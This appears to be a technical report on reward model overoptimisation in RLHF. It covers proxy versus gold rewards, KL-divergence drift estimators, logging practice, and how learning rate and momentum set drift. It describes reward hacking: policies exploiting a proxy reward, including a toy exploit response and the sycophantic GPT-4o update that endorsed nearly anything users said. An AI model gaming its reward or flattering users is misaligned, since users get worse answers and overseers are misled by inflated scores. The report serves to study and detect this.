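# Reward model overoptimisation: how policy drift depends on step size, momentum and update frequency

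## What reward model overoptimisation is, and which settings are at issue

Reward model overoptimisation is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model with reinforcement learning. People cannot grade every response the model produces during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's grades. They then adjust the language model so that the predicted grade goes up. The responses improve at first, but if training continues for long enough, the predicted grade keeps rising while people's actual opinion of the responses gets worse.

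OpenAI encountered a version of this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. Lambert explains what happened in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, drawing on OpenAI's own account. The company had used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and reinforcement learning increased that reward at the expense of its other rewards. Neither offline benchmarks nor A/B tests detected the problem.

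How soon a training run goes wrong depends on the quality of the reward model and on how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. That distance depends on settings the developer chooses, including the learning rate, momentum, batch size and number of updates.

### From human preferences to a frozen reward model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model usually serves as the initial policy, written π0. A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses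 to a prompt.

Next came the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a model with 6 billion parameters to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. For a pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. A difference of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

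In the last stage, the researchers froze the reward model and used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average score on it. The frozen model is called the proxy reward model because its score stands in for what people want. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides current post-training into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. Learned reward models are used mainly in preference fine-tuning.

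### Why true quality rises and then falls

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides an early measurement of overoptimisation with human judges. The researchers trained policies to varying degrees against one reward model for summaries, then asked people to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The researchers cited the reward model's limited capacity and its training data, a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, as reasons.

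Two mechanisms can make the proxy score diverge from true quality, and only one of them easily explains a fall in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with the case in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise. Choosing responses with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to raise the score. If quality X and noise Z are both normally distributed, expected quality rises with the score at the rate Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). With equal variances, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. Because this rate is never negative, this kind of noise can make quality rise less than the score but cannot make expected quality fall as the score rises.

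Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the comparison data, the reward model would learn to reward length, and reinforcement learning would then lengthen answers well past the point where extra length helps. They had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments of this type. Their explanation is still an interpretation, because the experiment did not isolate the cause.

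Overoptimisation differs from overfitting. As Lambert points out, an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets high proxy scores on new prompts too, so checking proxy scores on held-out prompts will not reveal overoptimisation.

### The standard experiment

Fitting a curve takes a great many human comparisons, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate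 Overoptimization* that the proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

Gao and colleagues then optimised policies against the proxies using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm also used to train InstructGPT, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and a few runs used 6 billion. Under both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparison data led to higher gold rewards. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked after almost the same amount of movement.

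The proxy and gold scores diverge in one prompt from the best-of-n runs. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The gold score then recovered to 0.55 for the best of 30,000, a response about a pothole. Scores on individual prompts are erratic, and the regular rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

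The experiment varied the proxy's size and data, the policy's size and, in one set of runs, a penalty on how far the policy moved from its starting point. It used the same PPO settings throughout, mostly defaults, so it doesn't show how changing the learning rate affects the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give different trends. The gold model also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

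Researchers still use this design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) evaluates policies with a gold reward model and records their movement every 50 optimisation steps. All its policies were trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but the penalty weight ranged from 0.005 to 0.1 and, for two of the models, was chosen by a sweep over six values.

### Measuring movement with KL divergence

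"Movement" needs a unit. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a trained policy π and the initial policy π0 it is

KL(π || π0) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π0(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt, and an average over prompts gives a figure for the whole policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. This quantity is the policy's drift.

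Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and the initial policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training raises A to 0.9 and lowers B to 0.1. The drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511, so their order matters. Moving A from 0.5 to 0.6 produces a drift of 0.020 nats, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 produces 0.082, so twice the shift produces about four times the drift. For this reason Gao and colleagues plot rewards against the distance d, the square root of the drift, which roughly doubles from 0.14 to 0.29 in the same comparison.

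When the initial policy has only two equally likely responses to a prompt, the drift cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Real prompts allow an enormous number of responses, most of them very improbable, so the drift can be far larger. For example, if the initial policy would give some response once in a thousand tries and the trained policy always gives it, the drift on that prompt is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

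A reward–drift curve shows average reward against drift over the course of training. The proxy reward and the gold reward each have one, and overoptimisation is the part of the gold curve beyond its peak.

### One training iteration, setting by setting

PPO alternates between collecting responses and learning from them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and the loop for language models has the same structure.

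In each training iteration, the current policy first generates responses to a batch of prompts (512 responses for InstructGPT). The version of the policy that generates them is called the behaviour policy.

The proxy reward model then scores each finished response. Most recipes subtract a KL penalty from this score to discourage drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, which subtracts β × (log π − log π0) at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. InstructGPT used a penalty weight β of 0.02.

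Raw scores are hard to use because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the policy writes. The program therefore subtracts an estimate of the expected score, and the difference is called the advantage. PPO gets this estimate from a value function, which is another network trained during the run. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later variant, uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Training should make responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

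Finally, the program shuffles the 512 responses into 8 minibatches of 64 and updates the policy's parameters once after each minibatch. InstructGPT's training made one pass over each set of responses, for 8 updates, before collecting new ones. The full run covered 256,000 responses, which works out to 500 iterations and 4,000 updates.

Because only the first of those updates uses responses from exactly the current policy, PPO limits how much the policy can gain from moving away from the version that wrote them. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy at the start of the iteration, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

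min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip holds ρ inside the stated interval and ε, the clipping range, is usually 0.2. If A is positive and ρ has already passed 1.2, the expression is flat, and the token adds nothing more to the gradient. If A is negative, the same happens below 0.8. A token that has moved in the wrong direction keeps its full gradient, which pushes it back.

On the first minibatch of an iteration, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters more as the program takes more updates on the same responses. In the robot tasks of Schulman and colleagues, which reuse each batch for several passes, the average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping does not cap total drift, because it compares the policy only with the policy from the start of the current iteration.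 A policy can therefore stay inside the clipping range at every iteration and still end up very far from π0.

### What an optimiser does with the gradient

Each update starts from a gradient, the list of the objective's derivatives with respect to every parameter, which gives the direction of steepest increase. The simplest rule adds a multiple of it to the parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η ĝ,

where η is the learning rate and ĝ the gradient computed from a minibatch. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or strictly ascent, since the aim is to raise the objective. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reserves the name SGD for updates on one example at a time and calls the common form mini-batch SGD. In supervised learning a patient researcher could compute the exact gradient by going through the whole dataset. For a language model in reinforcement learning, the whole dataset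 would be every response that the policy could write. Practical runs therefore always use an estimate, and the difference between the estimate and the exact gradient is sampling noise.

Momentum gives the optimiser a memory. In the form due to Polyak, the program keeps a running total u and moves along it:

u ← μu + ĝ, then θ ← θ + ηu,

with μ between 0 and 1. *Fundamentals of Regression* (2025) compares this to a body moving with friction, where the gradient acts as an acceleration and no longer as a velocity. Every update contains fading contributions from earlier minibatches, and in RLHF earlier versions of the policy wrote many of the responses in them.

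Nearly all RLHF recipes use Adam or a close relative. The method, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two moving averages for every parameter:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ĝ and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ².

Adam then changes the parameter by η × m / √v, after correcting both averages for having started at zero and adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The first average is a form of momentum, but it averages past gradients, whereas Polyak's form sums them. A momentum of 0.9 therefore means different things in the two methods. Kingma and Ba recommend decay rates of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 (neither is related to the penalty weight β). InstructGPT used 0.9 and 0.95, so its second average covers roughly the last 20 updates instead of about the last 1,000.

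Because Adam divides by √v, the learning rate roughly bounds how far any parameter can move in one update, and multiplying all gradients by ten does not change the update. If a developer doubles every reward and uses no KL penalty, SGD's steps double in length but Adam's stay the same.

Published recipes combine these settings differently. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) collects as many responses per iteration as InstructGPT but makes eight times as many updates on them. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, makes half as many updates as InstructGPT, at a higher learning rate. Its performance typically peaked very early in the run.

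| | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | *AlpacaFarm* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per iteration | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 32 | 256 |
| Passes over the responses | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Updates per iteration | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| Updates in the whole run | 4,000 | about 10,000 | about 1,560 |
| Peak learning rate | from a sweep, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
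| Penalty weight β | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 (human feedback), 0.002 (simulated) |

### Speed along the curve, or a different curve

All these settings can change how quickly drift accumulates. It is much less clear whether they also change the quality of the policy at a given amount of drift, and how a developer should treat them depends on the answer.

Two runs against the same proxy have the same cumulative step size, ηT, if one uses learning rate η for T updates and the other uses half the learning rate for twice as many. Suppose both reach a drift of 10 nats. If their gold rewards match there and at every smaller drift, the learning rate only affects how quickly a run moves along a fixed curve of gold reward against drift. The developer can then choose the learning rate for stability or cost and deal with overoptimisation by stopping at the right drift. If the gold rewards differ, the learning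 rate has changed the curve. Some settings would then yield more gold reward at the same drift, and a stopping point found under one setting could be wrong for another.

Some evidence favours a fixed curve. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on the drift, although they note that this result may be particularly sensitive to the other settings. But PPO and best-of-n trace clearly different curves from the same initial policy, so drift alone does not determine quality. A policy can also drift without changing either reward. Sampling noise could plausibly cause such drift, and the learning rate and batch size control how much of that noise reaches the parameters.

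Practical advice mostly doesn't address how step size, momentum and update frequency affect overoptimisation. The table of PPO settings in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes reward hacking to too small a penalty weight, "catastrophic forgetting" to too high a learning rate, and overfitting the batch to too many passes.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that division. It reports runs with Pythia, an open family of language models, in which a bonus for varied responses replaced the penalty on drift. Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but overoptimised at 10⁻⁶, although runs with a KL penalty remained stable at that higher rate. This result alone fits either answer, because steps ten times as long would also move a policy further along an unchanged curve. In the same experiments, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised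 severely at levels of drift where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not immediately collapse. Equal drift clearly did not mean equal quality, but because the comparison is between different models, it cannot show that the learning rate was responsible.

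## How to measure how far a policy has moved

To compare two learning rates at equal drift, a developer has to measure drift the same way in both runs. But libraries report different quantities under the name "KL", and some sampling settings produce negative estimates, although the true KL divergence cannot be negative. When people say a policy is "moving away from the reward model", they could mean that it is drifting from the initial policy, that its outputs are becoming less like the reward model's training data, or that the gap between proxy and gold reward is widening.

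### Drift, unfamiliar responses and the proxy–gold gap

Drift, KL(π || π0), is the easiest of these to measure. It requires only the probabilities that the trained and initial policies give to some sampled responses, without human labels or a gold model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning. But drift does not show whether the policy improved, and a safe amount for one model may be too much for another. The Pythia runs described above suggest this, although *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports only one run per setting, so chance may explain part of the difference between model sizes. Equal drift is also not a fair basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, whose KL is given by a formula in n.

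A reward model becomes unreliable on responses unlike those in its training data, so the distance from that data matters more directly than the distance from π0. In the standard pipeline, the two distances are the same at the start because annotators compare pairs of responses written by the initial policy. If the developer instead uses a reward model trained on another model's responses, the policy may write responses unlike that data at the first update, when its drift from π0 is zero. If one known model wrote the responses in the comparison data, the developer can replace π0 with that model in the KL formula. If the responses came from people or a mixture of models, there may be no probabilities to compare. A rougher check is to collect new comparisons between the current policy's responses and measure how often the reward model agrees with them.

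The proxy–gold gap is how far actual reward falls short of predicted reward. Since the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, the gap should compare changes in the two rewards since the start of training. If the proxy reward has risen by 2.0 and the gold reward by 0.8, the gap is 1.2. Measuring it requires a gold model or human judges, so most runs lack this measurement. A growing gap is not yet overoptimisation, because this report uses that word only for the stage at which true reward falls, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does. In the earlier example with independent noise, the gap widens forever but true reward never falls.

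### Estimating drift from sampled responses

Nobody can sum over every response a language model might write, so programs estimate the drift from a sample. The procedure that Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives in code has four steps, and the prompts should be a fixed set that the run does not train on:

1. Draw responses to the prompts from the current policy.
2. Run each response through both the current and the initial policy, and record the log-probability of every token.
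3. Subtract the initial policy's log-probability from the current policy's at each token, and add up the differences over the response.
4. Average the totals over all responses and prompts.

Suppose the current policy gives the three tokens in a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the initial policy gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The differences in log probability are 0.223, 0 and 1.099, so this response contributes 1.32 nats to the KL estimate.

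Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls this plain log-ratio k1 and compares it with an alternative, k3. With r = π0(y)/π(y),

k1 = −ln r and k3 = (r − 1) − ln r.

For responses drawn from π, the average of r is 1, so the extra term r − 1 averages to zero and both formulas have the correct mean. Because ln r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative. The two-response prompt from the previous section shows how both formulas behave. The initial policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training raises A's probability to 0.6 or 0.9.

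| | Value if A | Value if B | Average (true drift) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1, A at 0.6 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 | 0.199 |
| k3, A at 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| k1, A at 0.9 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| k3, A at 0.9 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

k3 varies about 36 times less than k1 at the smaller drift but has no advantage at the larger one. Schulman found a similar pattern with two normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3, so an estimate accurate to about 10% takes some 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, the ratios were 2 and 1.7. Schulman also tested k2 = ½(ln r)², whose average was 0.2% too high at the smaller KL and 25% too high at the larger one.

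Over whole responses, a policy often drifts by several nats, and k3 can then be much worse than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured its KL from the original on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The k3 estimate varied so much because the original model often wrote negative reviews and the trained model almost never did, so r was enormous when one appeared in the sample. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r.

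Their own estimator samples the responses but removes the randomness in the choice of each next token. At every position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions,

Σ π(v | prefix) ln(π(v | prefix) / π0(v | prefix)),

where v runs over the whole vocabulary, and then adds up the positions. This Rao–Blackwellised estimator, named after a theorem in statistics, is never negative and gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. It needs the full next-token distributions of both models, and vocabularies now typically hold 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, save memory by computing the KL exactly for the k most probable tokens and estimating the rest from the sampled token. For periodic measurements on a few hundred prompts, a program can process a few responses at a time, so the exact version is usually affordable. Otherwise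 k1 with more responses is the safer choice for drift from π0.

### When the estimator is part of the training objective

An estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient when used as the KL penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derived the gradients and trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward, as InstructGPT did, gives the correct gradient, and training was stable. Differentiating k1 as a term of the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Those runs were unstable at several penalty weights. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward but was stable with k3 in the loss, as GRPO uses it, although the gradient is then that of a different divergence, KL(π0 || π).

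Amini and colleagues found that even two estimators with correct gradients can lead to different results. They trained 18 models with k1 and 18 with the Rao–Blackwellised estimator, at penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.1, and identified the models that no other model beat on both reward and drift. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which is less noisy, produced 76% of these models and 95% of those with a drift below 5 nats. This is direct evidence from language models that gradient noise can lower the reward reached at a given drift. However, the reward was the sentiment classifier score that the models were trained to raise, so the experiment doesn't show that noise has the same effect on gold reward.

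### Per response or per token, and in which direction

The drift of a whole response is the sum of its expected per-token divergences. Some programs report that sum, and others report the average per token. GRPO's penalty, for example, averages k3 over the tokens of each response (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*). An average of 0.05 nats per token is 2.5 nats for a response of 50 tokens and 10 nats for one of 200. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* advises keeping the KL between 0 and 10, but its example settings cap responses at 32 tokens, so the range may not suit a model that writes whole pages.

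Length therefore confounds comparisons of drift. Total drift grows when a policy learns to write longer answers, even if its choice of each token changes no further, and can fall when a policy learns to write shorter ones, even while its per-token drift grows. Logging the per-token value and the mean length alongside the total separates the two effects. Length does not fully explain overoptimisation, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the win rate reached at a given KL, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

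The order of the two policies matters most when training introduces a new behaviour. If the trained policy gives some strange response 5% of the time, and the initial policy would have given it once in a billion tries, KL(π || π0) is 0.84 nats, but KL(π0 || π) is only 0.05 because samples from the initial policy almost never contain that response. For detecting reward hacking, the samples should therefore come from the trained policy. The reverse order is better suited to measuring what the model has lost. Lambert cites an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL(π0 || π), measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model lost, with an R² of 0.96.

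### How sampling settings distort the estimate

All these formulas assume that the responses are sampled from exactly the distribution used to compute their probabilities. Many text generators break this assumption by default, for instance by using top-k sampling, which samples only from the k most probable tokens.

If an initial policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and a trained policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the true drift is 0.311 nats. A generator that always picks the more probable response returns A every time, so k1 is always ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.405, and taking more samples doesn't change the average. A few negative k1 values are normal, and a small sample can have a negative average by chance, but an average that stays negative over many responses points to a fault like this one. Hugging Face warns that the fault also damages training. A negative estimate turns the KL penalty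 into a bonus, and training may increase that bonus more easily than it improves the responses. The recommended settings turn off top-k sampling, nucleus sampling (a similar cut-off based on total probability) and any minimum length.

Sampling at a low temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable, causes the same mismatch if the program scores the responses at a temperature of 1. If it also scores them at the low temperature, the estimate is valid but describes sharpened versions of both policies. The default in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* is 0.7, so the record of any drift measurement should include the temperature. It should also include the maximum response length, because a token limit excludes any drift that would have occurred beyond it.

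Old samples also make KL estimates unreliable. According to PyTorch's documentation page *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 stays non-negative on tokens that were not sampled from the current policy, but it no longer estimates the KL in either direction. During training, the current policy has usually changed since the behaviour policy generated the batch. A correct estimate would weight each term by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's penalty omits this weight. For monitoring, drawing new responses from the current policy is simpler.

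### Movement between consecutive versions

The consecutive KL, KL(πₜ || πₜ₋₁), is also worth logging, where πₜ is the policy at the end of iteration t. It measures how much one iteration changed the policy, whereas drift measures the net change since the start. Consecutive policies are usually close, so the k3 estimator is accurate and swapping the two policies hardly changes the KL.

The KL divergences between consecutive policies do not add up to the KL between the first policy and the last. For small movements, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in the same direction produce about a hundred times the KL of one step. Noisy steps partly cancel, so ten of them produce much less.

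*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* plots both series. With a KL penalty, the consecutive KL stayed bounded, even in runs where the penalty was too weak to prevent eventual overoptimisation. With an entropy bonus instead, the consecutive KL kept growing, including in runs that looked healthy early on. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, even a clipping range of 10⁻⁴ did not stop the growth. A rising consecutive KL is therefore a useful warning, but overoptimisation can also occur while it stays low.

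In 2026, attention has shifted towards this kind of short-range movement. Lambert describes recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that drop the penalty on drift from the initial policy π0 and instead limit how far the trained policy departs from the one that generated the responses. Those recipes rely largely on verifiable rewards, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimisation. Training against a learned proxy still requires monitoring drift from π0.

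### A minimal log

The average drift over prompts can be small even when the policy has moved far on a few of them. If 98 prompts have a drift of 2 nats and two have a drift of 100, the mean is just under 4. The log should therefore include the upper end of the distribution across prompts, with each prompt's drift estimated from several responses so that one unusual response isn't mistaken for large drift on that prompt. The last column of the table below gives the nearest metric in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning.

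| Quantity | What it helps to detect | Nearest TRL metric |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per response, with its standard error | Total movement from π0 | `objective/kl` |
| Drift per token, and mean response length | Drift that comes from longer responses | none |
| Median, 95th percentile and maximum drift across prompts | A few prompts with extreme drift | none |
| Consecutive KL | Iterations that change the policy more and more | `policy/approxkl_avg` |
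| Proxy reward on held-out prompts | Progress on the training objective | `objective/scores` |
| Gold reward or human comparisons, at selected checkpoints | The fall in true quality | none |
| Share of responses that reach the token limit | Drift lost to the cut-off | `val/num_eos_tokens` |

Each entry should include the number of updates and the current learning rate, so that the developer can later plot reward against either drift or cumulative step size. Running the measurement once before training starts is also a useful test of the measurement code. The two policies are identical then, so every k1 value should be zero. A nonzero value points to a fault, such as scoring the two models with different software or numerical precision.

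## How step size, momentum and step count set drift when gradients are exact

A developer who knew the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward could predict drift from the learning rate and the number of updates. Practical runs have only sampled estimates of that gradient, but the calculation is short and shows what each setting would do without sampling noise.

### The basic law

The law below is a derivation, not a measurement. It assumes that the gradient, g, stays nearly constant during training. Each SGD update then moves the parameters by ηg, so T updates move them by

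Δθ ≈ ηTg.

The Fisher matrix F converts this movement into drift. It is the average of (∇ log π)(∇ log π)ᵀ over prompts and responses, and is large in directions where a small parameter change greatly changes response probabilities. Zhang and Ba give the KL divergence between a policy and a slightly changed copy as ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the change. The law also assumes that F stays nearly constant.

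*LoGRA* (2026) shows why this expression has no term linear in Δθ. At the start of an update, the slope of the KL equals minus the sum of the rates at which the token probabilities change. Since probabilities always add up to 1, those rates sum to zero, so the slope is zero.

Substituting ηTg for Δθ gives

drift ≈ ½η²T² gᵀFg and reward gain ≈ ηT|g|².

Doubling either the learning rate or the number of updates therefore quadruples the drift but only doubles the gain, because the gain is proportional to the distance d, the square root of the drift. If a run has drifted 0.5 nats after 100 updates, the law predicts 2 nats after 200 and 8 nats after 400. When the learning rate changes during the run, the sum of the learning rates replaces ηT. A linear decay to zero halves that sum and so quarters the drift.

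The learning rate η and the number of updates T appear only as the product ηT. Two runs with the same ηT end with the same parameters and give the same responses, so they have the same proxy and gold rewards. Under these assumptions, the learning rate only changes how fast a policy moves along the reward–drift curve.

### A case with an exact solution

For one kind of update, the natural gradient, the result holds exactly at any drift. The program multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix before each step, which gives the direction of fastest improvement when distance is measured in KL. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable logit for every response. A logit is a number that the softmax function exponentiates and rescales into a probability. The natural gradient for each logit is the reward of that response minus the current average reward. Subtracting the same average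 from every logit has no effect on the probabilities, so each update in effect adds ηr(y) to the logit of response y. After T updates,

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(λr(y)), with λ = ηT.

This is called exponential tilting. With λ = 2, if one response scores one point higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e², or about 7.4.

Suppose the proxy rewards of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting shifts the mean to λ and leaves the variance at 1. The reward gain is therefore λ, and the drift is λ²/2. A learning rate of 0.01 and 200 updates give λ = 2, a gain of 2 and a drift of 2 nats. Doubling either setting gives a gain of 4 and a drift of 8 nats.

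The tilted policy is also the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β = 1/λ. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that its gain equals β times the sum of KL(π || π0) and KL(π0 || π). In the example, β is 0.5 and both divergences are 2 nats, so this formula also gives a gain of 2.

No training method could get more reward from this drift. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the gain is at most √(2σ² × drift) if high rewards are no more common under the initial policy than under a normal distribution with variance σ². The normal example reaches this limit exactly. A reward distribution with a heavier upper tail can raise the limit.

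### The update rule can change the curve

Overoptimisation can occur without any sampling noise. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is ordinary, B is better, and C is a rare response that exploits the proxy. The initial policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2. Natural-gradient training gives these averages:

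| λ | Updates at η = 0.01 | Updates at η = 0.02 | Drift (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 1.3 | 130 | 65 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 2.31 | 1.56 | −0.74 |

The gold reward peaks at a drift of about 0.25 nats whichever learning rate the developer chooses, but the higher rate reaches that peak in half as many updates.

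When ordinary gradient steps on the same logits reach a drift of 0.58 nats, the proxy reward is 0.91 and the gold reward is 0.89, twice the gold reward under the natural gradient at that drift. The ordinary gradient for each logit is π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. The factor π(y) is small for the rare response C, so its logit hardly moves at first. The natural gradient removes that factor, so it gains more proxy reward per nat but also moves towards the exploit sooner. With enough updates, ordinary gradient steps would also eventually favour C.

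Even with exact gradients, changing the optimiser can alter the reward–drift curve when changing the learning rate does not. The size of the difference here depends on each response having its own logit. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on common responses also changes the probabilities of rare ones.

Language-model training does not use the exact natural gradient. Computing it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. For a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ entries.

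Practical methods appear to gain much less proxy reward than tilting would allow. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each level of drift from 10,000 responses per prompt, sampled from the initial policy. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to respond safely to harmful prompts. Even the best PPO and GRPO runs from an extensive sweep of settings stayed well below the estimated limit at every level of drift tested. The experiment does not show how much of this shortfall comes from the update rule and how much from sampling noise.

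### Momentum and its two conventions

If the gradient is constant, the running total in Polyak's form of momentum is g(1 − μᵗ)/(1 − μ) after t updates. Adding up these totals over T updates shows that momentum replaces ηT with

λ = η/(1 − μ) × [T − μ(1 − μᵀ)/(1 − μ)].

The factor 1/(1 − μ) appears because every gradient keeps contributing to later updates. The subtracted term accounts for the start of the run, before the running total of gradients has built up. With μ = 0.9, this term reduces drift by the equivalent of about 9 updates.

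Optimisers that average past gradients multiply each new one by 1 − μ, which removes the factor 1/(1 − μ) from the formula. The two conventions give very different results in the normal example with η = 0.01 and T = 200:

| Momentum | λ, which equals the reward gain | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| μ = 0.9, summed | 19.1 | 182 |
| μ = 0.9, averaged | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| μ = 0.99, averaged | 1.14 | 0.65 |

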